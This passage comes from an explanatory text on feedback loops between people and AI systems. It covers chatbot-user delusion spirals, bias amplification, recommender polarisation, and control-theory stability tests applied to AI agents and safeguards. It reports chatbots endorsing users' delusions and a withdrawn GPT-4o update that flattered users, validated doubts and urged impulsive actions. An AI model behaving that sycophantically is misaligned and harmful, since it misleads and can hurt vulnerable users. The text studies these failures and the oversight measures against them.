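Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a model of two-way influence to 390,447 messages from 19 real users, most of whom they recruited through a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. In the fitted model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the log-odds that later messages will do so too. With each further message from the speaker being influenced, this effect shrinks by a fixed factor, which is the pole of that path of influence.

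The fitted averages give the following values. The total is the sum of the effects on all later messages, and it equals the effect on the next message divided by one minus the pole.

| Path | Pole | Effect on next message | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.22 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| User to own later messages | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 0.76 | 0.95 | 4.0 |

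A user's message has the largest immediate effect, but it fades quickly. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages does the most to keep a delusion going. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

These four poles describe how each influence fades. To test whether the whole loop is stable, we have to convert log-odds to probabilities. If a share P of messages endorses delusions, a small rise in log-odds raises that share by about P(1 − P) times as much. When P is 29 per cent for the chatbot and 15 per cent for the user, as in the sample overall, the matrix of total effects has a spectral radius of about 0.9. When P reaches 50 per cent for the chatbot, the radius is about 1.1. One delusional message then leads to more than one further delusional message on average, until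 the probabilities level off. This is a crude linearisation of a random process, but it suggests that a conversation can be stable while delusional messages are rare and become unstable once they are common.

The evidence that chatbots and users influence each other is that removing the path from chatbot to user made the model fit significantly worse. This shows that chatbot messages help predict later user messages, but as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that they cause them. An outside event could affect both. The study also can't show how common such loops are, because its 19 people were selected for severe episodes.

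### From people to AI and back

A bias can also spread through training data. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 people in total, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "sad" for 65 per cent of new arrays. Another 50 people chose "sad" about half the time before they interacted with the network. They then judged each array themselves before seeing the network's answer, and over six blocks of these trials the share they judged "sad" rose from 51 to 61 per cent.

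When people replaced the network, the loop no longer amplified the bias. A group that learned from the original answers chose "sad" 55 per cent of the time, and the people who saw that group's answers did not become measurably more biased.

A bias of 3.1 percentage points in the first group became one of 11.4 points in the last block, which suggests a loop gain of about 3.7. The gain can't be fixed at that value, because three trips round the loop would then produce a bias of more than 150 points, and the maximum is 50. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the people it had influenced, so they measured one pass rather than a closed loop.

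How much the network amplified the bias depended on how noisy its training labels were. When the labels were accurate except for a 3-point bias, the network reproduced that bias. When they were random with the same bias, it classified every array as sad, a bias of 50 points. If labels contain no information about the faces, the most accurate strategy is to always choose the more common label. Less noisy labels can therefore reduce the loop gain even if their average bias stays the same.

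The effect also appeared with other tasks. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen moved to the right. An algorithm that overestimated this by 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5. In another, people saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. Afterwards, they chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38 per cent of trials, up from 32 per cent. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

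### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Training a model on user approval can make it more sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

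The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of signal. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the user response. Like the language model that judged its own essays, the trial shared the bias it was supposed to detect. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A rating given immediately after an answer cannot reflect an effect on the user that takes weeks to develop.

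OpenAI added that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The linear model shows how such changes can be harmful together. If a is 1.10 and each of two changes adds 0.07 to it, either change alone raises the final view from 1.7p to 3.1p, but both together raise it to 25p. OpenAI did not measure anything like a, so this example only illustrates the mechanism.

In this episode, the model changed in a harmful way and people intervened within days. This does not show that approval would have driven sycophancy up indefinitely, and the evidence on what users want is mixed. In the 2025 preprint of Cheng and colleagues' paper, people trusted a sycophantic model more than a non-sycophantic one and were more likely to say they would return. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results would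 make sense if people like some agreement but not too much. Approval would then push a model towards a certain level of sycophancy and no further. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

### Which part of the decision the loop alters

The user-assistant model includes only changes in the user's view. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five types of feedback loop by what an automated decision changes. In their simulation, a platform lost most of one user group.

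| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who uses the system | non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | representation |
| Individual | the person | news recommendations shift a reader's opinion | historical |
| Feature | the recorded data about the person | a repaid loan raises a credit score | measurement |
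| Outcome | the result that the model predicts | a higher interest rate makes default more likely | measurement |
| Model | the training or test data | police record crime only where they patrol | representation |

Representation bias means the data leave out or underrepresent some people. Historical bias means the data accurately describe differences that earlier unfair treatment produced. Measurement bias means the data describe some groups less accurately than others. The difference between historical and measurement bias matters for repairs because better measurement can correct a credit score that misrepresents a borrower, but it cannot undo a change in the borrower's finances.

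A recommender can create all five loops. In one of their simulations, Pagan and colleagues joined a recommender to a simple model of opinion change. Let θ be a user's interest in an item, from 0 to 1. The platform recommends the item (d = 1) if it predicts an interest above 0.5 and does not otherwise (d = 0). In the simplest version, with accurate predictions, interest then moves a fraction k of the way towards what the platform showed:

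θ(t+1) = (1 − k)θ(t) + k·d.

The rule is linear on each side of the threshold, with a pole at 1 − k, inside the unit circle, but the two sides have different equilibria, 0 and 1. If k is 0.1, users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 reach 0.06 and 0.94 after 20 rounds. The simulated users polarised in the same way, and an initial difference between two groups grew. The polarisation lasts because each user's loop is stable.

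The polarisation follows from the assumption that recommendations pull users' interests towards the recommended content, so the simulation gives no evidence of how strong this pull is on a real platform. To measure its strength, k, a platform would have to randomise some recommendations and then ask the same users about their interests over time, because clicks depend on what the platform offered as well as on users' interests.

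### Hidden feedback loops

A developer may not know that a model's predictions are returning as data. For example, a model that predicts house prices may train on sales in which buyers and sellers relied on its predictions. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, treat the whole probability distribution of prediction errors as the loop's state. For a single predicted number, their main condition is that the density of errors at step t stays below a curve of the form

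ψₜ·|g(ψₜx)|,

where x is the error, g is a fixed function with a finite integral, and ψₜ sets how narrow the curve is. If ψₜ grows without limit, all errors shrink to zero. If ψₜ falls to zero, the errors spread without limit.

When the distribution keeps its shape and only its width changes, a loop with a fixed rule must have ψₜ = cᵗ for some constant c. Each step then multiplies the typical error by 1/c, so 1/c is again a pole.

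Veprikov and colleagues simulated such loops with 2,000 artificial records. A model's prediction, plus random scatter, replaced the true value with probability u, the "usage". The scatter's variance was s times that of the model's current errors. They call s "adherence", although a lower s means that people follow the predictions more closely. When u was 1, errors shrank towards zero with s at 0 and spread with s at 3. When u was 0.1 and s was 0.9, they hardly changed.

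A rough calculation explains these results. If the records that are not replaced keep their current values, each full round multiplies the error variance by 1 − u + us, which is above 1 exactly when s is above 1. If fresh true records are used instead of those retained records, the old variance is multiplied only by us, and the fresh records add a constant amount. With u = 0.5 and s = 1.5, the variance grows by 25 per cent a round without fresh records and settles at twice its original value with them. Fresh records therefore have the same role as the user's independent prior, and with either one the loop can be stable but still have a large error.

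A house-price model's error can shrink to zero even when its prices make no sense, because the model, like the bank's lending model, helps produce the data its error is measured against. If everyone sells at the predicted price, the model will appear perfect.

### Differences, reactions and departures

A linear model with one set of weights represents all users as alike, which can hide instability in a minority. Suppose 90 per cent of users give the assistant a weight of 0.15 and the other 10 per cent a weight of 0.65, with a = 1.2 and v = 0.05 for everyone. The average weight is 0.20 and the average pole is 0.99, as before. But most users have a pole of 0.98 and settle at 2.5p, while the minority have a pole of 1.08 and no equilibrium.

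People can even respond in opposite directions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) studied 336 people talking to chatbots that tried to persuade them. Those with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. For these entrenched users, w is negative, so a correction that would help most people could make things worse.

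Users may also change their weights when they notice the assistant's influence. In the linear model, raising a from 1.2 to 1.5 would move the pole from 0.99 to 1.05. But if the user notices the flattery, cuts w to 0.05 and keeps 90 per cent of the old view, the pole is 0.975 and the final view is only 2p. The more sycophantic assistant would then distort the user's view less. Some users do react like this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed posts in which some people complained that ChatGPT's feedback became meaningless once they saw that it would validate any position, while others valued the support.

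*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. These users quickly detect extreme sycophancy and become sceptical. Their awareness reduces the spiraling, but they still spiral into false beliefs more often than they would with a chatbot whose errors are unrelated to their views.

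Users may also misjudge how strongly an algorithm influences them. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, people thought that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Users' beliefs about the source can also change the loop's gain. When Glickman and Sharot labelled the face-judging network as another person, the rate of "sad" answers in the last block was 55 per cent instead of 61.

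People also adapt deliberately to decisions that affect them, creating what Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial feedback loop. For example, applicants may study for a college's admissions test, which can raise their scores without preparing them better for the course. If the college then changes the test, applicants will change what they study, so a response measured under the old test may not predict behaviour under the new one.

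Finally, users can leave, which changes the average rating even if nobody's view changes. Suppose half of an assistant's users rate an idea 0 and half rate it 10, and each month a tenth of those who rate it 0 leave because the assistant keeps praising the idea. The average among remaining users rises from 5 to 7.8 in a year. An analyst who fitted a growth rate to those averages would conclude that the assistant was changing minds. To separate persuasion from departure, the analyst would have to follow the same people over time, including those who stopped using the assistant.

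## Which stability tests work without a linear model?

In the linear user model, the assistant always multiplied the user's view by the same number. A real assistant may flatter the user one day and object the next, so its loop with the user has no fixed pole. A developer who knows only that its replies are never more than 1.2 times as strong as the user's view can still prove that the loop is stable. Several tests use limits like this on how the parts respond, instead of their exact equations. One is contraction, which gave the condition for repeated retraining, and the table lists five others.

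| Test | What the analyst must know | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-gain theorem | the worst-case gain of each part | bounded inputs have bounded effects | rejects many stable loops |
| Circle criterion | an exact linear part, and two slopes that confine the rest | return to equilibrium from every start | needs a loop that splits this way |
| Lyapunov function | a quantity that falls along every path | return from every start in a region where it falls | no general recipe for finding one |
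| Input-to-state stability | how the state responds to disturbances of any size | a bounded disturbance leaves a bounded error | fails for many loops that are stable when undisturbed |
| Average dwell time | how fast each rule settles, and how much a switch can set it back | stability despite switching | often demands slower switching than necessary |

### The small-gain theorem

Lecture notes from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, define a system's gain as its largest amplification from input to output, whether or not the system is linear. Suppose two parts with gains γ₁ and γ₂ form a loop and an outside signal u enters it. The signal e that reaches the first part consists of u plus whatever comes back. With |e| as the greatest size of e over time,

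|e| ≤ |u| + γ₁γ₂|e|, and so |e| ≤ |u|/(1 − γ₁γ₂),

provided that γ₁γ₂ is below 1. A full proof starts with finite periods, over which e is certainly finite. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, developed conditions of this kind without assuming that a system is linear or that its rule stays the same.

In the user model, the view follows x(t+1) = 0.75x(t) + 0.20r(t) + 0.05p, where r is the assistant's reply and p is the user's independent prior. If replies never exceed a size R, they add at most 0.20R/(1 − 0.75) = 0.8R to the view in the long run, so the user's gain is 0.8. If the assistant's gain is 1.2, the product of the two gains is 0.96 and the loop is stable. The prior contributes 0.2p by itself, so the view ends up no larger than 0.2p/(1 − 0.96) = 5p. This equals the equilibrium for a constant amplification of 1.2, but the limit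 also covers an assistant that changes its behaviour every round.

A stable loop can also fail the theorem's test, because the test uses the size of each response but not its sign. Suppose the assistant always argues against the user, replying −1.5x. Its gain is 1.5 and the product of the gains is 1.2, so the loop fails. Yet the loop's pole is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, so the user's view settles quickly. For a constant amplification a, the loop is stable whenever a is between −8.75 and 1.25, but it passes the test only when a is between −1.25 and 1.25.

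Analysts can recover some of this loss by separating what they know from what they don't. Gradient descent is a good example, because the plain theorem cannot handle it at all. The optimiser adds up gradients, so a constant gradient moves the weights without limit and the optimiser's gain is infinite. Anagnostides and Panageas present a solution by Hu and Lessard. Suppose the loss has a curvature between 1 and 9. With x measured from the minimum, the gradient is 5x plus a remainder no larger than 4|x|. A step size of 0.2 cancels the known part exactly, which leaves

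x(k+1) = −0.2 · remainder.

The distance from the minimum therefore shrinks by at least a fifth per step. For curvatures between μ and L, the same argument gives a factor of (L − μ)/(L + μ). The argument depends on knowing the curvature limits, which are rarely known for a deployed AI system.

### The circle criterion

The circle criterion applies to loops made of a linear part and one element that is nonlinear or changes over time, provided that element's output always lies between a and b times its input. In the second part of the same 1966 work, Zames expressed the condition using circles in the plane of the Nyquist curve. If a and b are positive and the linear part is stable on its own, the curve must neither touch nor encircle a disc whose diameter runs from −1/a to −1/b. When a equals b, the disc shrinks to a point and the test becomes the Nyquist criterion. When a is zero, the disc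 becomes everything to the left of the vertical line through −1/b.

The three-stage process 1/(s + 1)³ from earlier shows how the allowed correction depends on what is known. Its gain is 1, so the small-gain theorem allows corrections up to the size of the deviation. The real part of its Nyquist curve has a minimum of −¼, at ω = 1, so the circle criterion allows corrections up to four times the deviation.

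| What the analyst knows about the correction | Test | Strengths guaranteed safe |
|---|---|---|
| only its size | small-gain theorem | below 1 |
| it always opposes the deviation, but its strength may change over time | circle criterion | below 4 |
| it opposes the deviation by a nonlinear rule that never changes | Popov criterion | below 8 |
| it is a constant multiple of the deviation | pole test | below 8 |

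The third row uses Popov's criterion, which LTH dates to 1960, when he solved a problem that Lur'e and Postnikov had posed in 1944. In this loop, the guaranteed range doubles if the rule is known never to change. When users supply the correction, 4 is the more prudent limit, because their responses change as they tire of warnings and learn to avoid filters. *Stability Condition of a Class of Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (Hagiwara, Miyake and colleagues, 1999) develops an intermediate test for elements that change only slightly over time.

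### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls along every path the loop can take. If it falls towards zero, the state must approach the equilibrium. An analyst who finds such a function can therefore show that the loop settles without solving its equations.

For the loop x′ = −x + x³, the function V = x² changes at the rate −2x²(1 − x²). This rate is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1, so V gives the whole region of attraction, which the linearized loop's pole at −1 cannot give.

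The choice of function matters. Rule A of the earlier switching example turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), which can double the ordinary distance from zero. But V = |x| + 3|y| starts at 3|y| or more and becomes 2|y|, so it falls by at least a third at every step.

Finding such a function is the hard part. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, notes that there is no general method for nonlinear systems and that constructing one directly is rarely feasible for large systems. Failing to find a function is therefore weak evidence that a loop is unstable.

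### Input-to-state stability

Real loops receive disturbances all the time. A loop is input-to-state stable if its state always satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D),

where D is the largest disturbance. The first term fades with time, and the second is zero when there is no disturbance. A loop with this property forgets where it started and then stays within a distance that depends only on D.

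Stability without disturbances does not imply this. Mironchenko gives the example

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂x₁² and x₂′ = −x₂.

x₂ always decays, and x₁ decays from every starting value if x₂ is zero. But if both start positive and the product of their starting values exceeds 2, x₁ becomes infinite. If both start at 2, this takes only 0.35 time units. The decaying output of x₂ is enough to make x₁ diverge, even though x₁ does not feed back into x₂. A team that tested two AI components separately, each with clean inputs, could miss the same kind of failure.

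If both parts of a loop are input-to-state stable (ISS), a version of the small-gain theorem can test whether the loop is stable. *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications* (Jiang, Teel and Praly, 1994) lets each part's gain depend on the size of the signal. Roughly, a signal of any size must come back smaller after passing through both gain functions. Suppose one part can turn a signal of size r into r² and the other can turn it into ½√r. One trip around the loop gives r/2 starting from the first part and r/4 starting from the second, so the loop passes the test even though r² has no fixed gain.

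### Average dwell time

Some loops switch between rules that are each stable. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, limit the number of switches N in any period of length T by

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ.

Here τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows an occasional burst of quick switches. They prove that for any bounded, closed family of stable linear rules, a large enough τ makes the switching loop stable, whatever N₀ is. The result extends to nonlinear rules if each has a suitable Lyapunov function and these functions differ from each other by at most a constant factor.

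Rules A and B show where the limit comes from. Rule B turns (x, y) into (0, 2x) and has the Lyapunov function 3|x| + |y|. Each step reduces the active rule's function to at most two-thirds of its previous value. At a switch, the analyst changes to the other rule's function, which can be up to three times as large. The decay outweighs these jumps if switches are, on average, more than ln 3/ln 1.5 (about 2.7) steps apart.

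This limit is stricter than necessary, because the state becomes zero as soon as either rule applies twice in a row. Replacing the weight of 3 with 1,000 lowers the required average time between switches to 1.11 steps. With a better Lyapunov function, the test can therefore allow much faster switching in the same loop.

A minimum interval between switches is also a different guarantee from a minimum average interval. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give an example where a lower limit ensures stability if every interval meets it, but not if only the average does.

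### One decay margin for an agent's powers

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (March 2026), Eslami and Yu combine several of these ideas for AI agents that run physical systems. They define agency as the authority to change parts of the controller while it is running, and divide it into levels, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it.

| Level | What the agent may change | Resulting loop |
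|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing, since it follows a fixed policy | fixed rule |
| 2 | its parameters and memory | rule that changes over time |
| 3 | which tool or controller it uses, from a given set | switching |
| 4 | how the modules connect, for example by adding a planner | gradual change plus structural jumps |
| 5 | its goals and the controller's design, within permitted limits | a design that evolves together with the system |

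Their stability condition treats these powers as costs that share one budget:

γ > L_θρ + L_dη + βτ̄ + ln ν_σ/τ_σ + ln ν_c/τ_c.

The left side, γ, is the rate at which a Lyapunov function falls when the agent changes nothing and there is no delay. Adaptation at speed ρ reduces this rate by L_θρ, redesign at speed η reduces it by L_dη, and a total delay of τ̄, which includes reasoning and tool calls, reduces it by βτ̄. The last two terms account for switching controllers and rearranging modules. Each such event can multiply the Lyapunov function by ν, and τ is the average time between events.

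An agent that adapts faster must therefore switch less often or respond with less delay. When several agents control different terms, no agent can check the condition alone. Eslami and Yu suggest a shared budget or a supervisor but leave the method to future work.

The condition was tested in simulations of second-order plants (systems whose state is two numbers), without a language model. The simulated budget has three costs and no separate term for redesign.

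| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Remaining margin | 0.217 | −4.662 |

In the stable run, the rules switched every 4 seconds on average. By this budget, the remaining margin would let the rules switch about every 1.9 seconds on average or let the delay rise from 0.03 to about 0.12 seconds, but not both.

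The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a negative margin does not prove that a loop is unstable. Two runs cannot establish Eslami and Yu's claim that the sign of the margin is a reliable early indicator of instability, especially when the second run adapts 23 times as fast, switches ten times as often and has nearly seven times the delay. Runs with margins just below zero would be a much better test.

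The largest cost in the unstable run belongs to the adaptive parameter, which does not appear in the plant equation and so, as printed, cannot affect the plant's state. The decay rate of 0.609 comes from one mode's matrix alone and leaves out the plant's delayed term. With no delay, that term adds to the matrix and moves the slowest pole from −0.609 to about −0.10. A quadratic Lyapunov function can then fall at no more than twice that rate, about 0.20, which is less than the stable run's total cost of 0.392. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the stable run settles, although it did.

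Eslami and Yu predict that without delay or adaptation, the loop is stable when the average dwell time exceeds 1.30 seconds. They report a simulated stability boundary of about 1.2 seconds in their discussion of a figure, but about 1.35 in its caption. A boundary of 1.35 would mean that some runs above 1.30 seconds were unstable, which contradicts a sufficient condition for stability, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or imprecise. With the corrected decay rate and their value of ν, the guaranteed threshold would be at least 3.9 seconds, so the close match between prediction and simulation is not good evidence for the theory.

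The theorem for all five terms is also flawed, because two of its requirements conflict. While the parameters and design are frozen, the Lyapunov function must fall towards zero but also stay above a multiple of their squared size, which is impossible if a parameter is frozen at a nonzero value. The theorem for adaptation and switching alone avoids this conflict, and the larger one probably could too if its Lyapunov function measured only the plant and the agent's memory. The idea of a shared margin is sound, but these simulations do not show that the budget can predict which real agents will be stable.

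### A language model's error as a disturbance

Du and Chan's September 2026 survey treats the language model as a source of error instead of analysing its internal behaviour. For a setting θ that the model supplies to a conventional controller, they write

θ = θ* + δ,

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ the error, including any hallucination. If the controller's output changes by at most L per unit of θ, the error disturbs that output by at most L|δ|. An input-to-state stable inner loop then keeps the resulting deviation bounded. For example, if the inner loop removes a fifth of any deviation per round, L is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2, the deviation ends up no larger than 0.5 × 2/0.2 = 5.

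Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem" because it leaves open where the limit on δ comes from. They call this gap the field's most important open theoretical problem and note that a model's true error rate cannot be inferred from its confidence.

Their condition allows large errors if these are sufficiently rare, but a rare error can become likely over a long run. Suppose 3,000 independent tests produce no error above 2. We can then say with 95 per cent confidence that such errors occur in less than about 0.1 per cent of calls. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a run of 1,000 independent calls still has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. The 0.1 per cent bound also holds only if the tests resemble the calls in use, and a feedback loop can give the model inputs that nobody tested.

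Similarly, the largest amplification found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst-case gain, however many tests are run. Changing one character can reverse the meaning of an instruction, so there is no reason to expect untested inputs to behave like nearby tested ones.

It is easier to impose a limit on a model's output than to discover one. If the software lets a model set a filter's threshold only between 40 and 60, the error cannot exceed 20, whatever the model writes. The inner loop must be stable at every setting in this range, and the range must include settings that work, since limiting the error does not make the setting correct. Similarly, *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) proves that a neural controller can keep a loop input-to-state stable through repeated updates if its gain stays within a fixed limit and the updates meet a further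 condition. That limit is part of the controller's design, but general-purpose language models have no such limit built in.

Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the physical action. They are strongest when a model writes controller code that engineers verify before use, weaker when it adjusts a certified controller, and weakest when it issues commands directly. In the last case, a safety filter can alter each command by the smallest amount that keeps the system within a safe region. This requires numerical values for the state and the region's boundary, which are available for a robot arm but not for a conversation. For actions such as deleting a file, software can instead check each proposed action against explicit rules and block any that break them.

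### What can be measured instead

Delay, switching frequency and the speed of parameter changes all appear in an agent's logs. Zhang and colleagues define another useful quantity, control lag, as the number of steps between when an anomaly is detected and when a corrective signal reaches the model. The other constants in Eslami and Yu's budget depend on a Lyapunov function, which nobody has for a conversation or a general-purpose agent.

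Without a linear model, an operator could still estimate by experiment how much adaptation slows recovery. The operator could disturb the system with adaptation switched off, measure how quickly a chosen score recovers, and repeat the test with adaptation on. If the score recovers at 10 per cent a round in the first test and 6 per cent in the second, adaptation has reduced the observed recovery rate by two-fifths. The result would hold only for that score and for similar disturbances.

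Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, propose a test that needs no worst-case limit. They define "AI dynamics stability" through P(t), the statistical relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs at step t. The change at each step is

D(t) = KL(P(t) ‖ P(t−1)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The system is stable in this sense if D never increases, except when outside circumstances change.

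Passing this test does not ensure that the system settles. If its outputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean rises by 1 at every step, D is always ½, so the system passes while its mean grows without limit. A system that does settle can also fail the test. One of the earlier retraining examples moved through 0, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.25 on its way back to zero. If these values are the means of normal distributions with variance 1, D falls from 8 to 0 and then rises to ½.

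Ullrich and colleagues treat D as a Lyapunov function, which measures the distance from an equilibrium, but D measures only the size of the latest step. Comparing each version's answers to a fixed set of prompts with those of a trusted reference version would detect the steady drift that D misses.

The definition also applies only to systems with an internal memory that changes during use. Ullrich and colleagues classify ordinary transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as having no such memory. An agent that stores notes between sessions might qualify, but the test would then cover the agent and its software, not just the model.

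### Rate limits, hysteresis and minimum intervals

These theorems justify several simple safeguards, even where nobody can calculate the exact safe settings. A rate limit restricts how far an agent may change its parameters in a given time, which reduces the destabilizing effect of adaptation. If an agent's memory or tools become slower, the theorems imply that it should switch strategies less often.

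Hysteresis prevents an agent from switching back and forth when two options are nearly equal. Suppose a router selects one model when a score rises above 5 and another when it falls below −5, and keeps the current model in between. If the score can change by at most 2 points an hour, at least five hours must pass between switches. Eslami and Yu prove that, in general, the time between switches is at least the distance between the two thresholds divided by the score's maximum rate of change.

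Hespanha and Morse analyse a form of hysteresis that doesn't require a maximum speed. Each of m candidate controllers receives a score based on its past prediction errors, with older errors fading at a rate f. The supervisor switches only when the current controller's score is at least 1 + h times that of the best rival. Apart from an initial allowance, the average interval is then at least

ln(1 + h)/(f·m).

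With three candidate models and errors that fade at 10 per cent a day, a router that requires a 10 per cent advantage before switching is guaranteed to average about eight hours between switches. Requiring a 50 per cent advantage raises this to about 1.4 days. Adding models shortens the guaranteed interval, so a router with many models must require a larger advantage to keep the same interval.

Event triggers, which act only once the state has drifted far enough, also need a minimum time between updates. In a poorly designed loop, updates could come faster and faster until infinitely many fell within a finite time. Mironchenko presents a theorem by Tabuada that rules this out for nonlinear loops that are input-to-state stable with respect to measurement errors and meet some smoothness conditions. For any bounded set of starting states, such a loop has a minimum time between updates.

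A fixed minimum interval is the easiest of these devices to enforce, but it can be dangerous in a nonlinear loop. Hespanha and Morse warn that if a controller must stay in place, the state may become infinite before the next permitted switch. A platform's moderation filter could have a milder version of this problem if its settings were locked for a day while a new kind of abuse spread within hours. A limit on the average interval is safer here because it allows an occasional emergency change.
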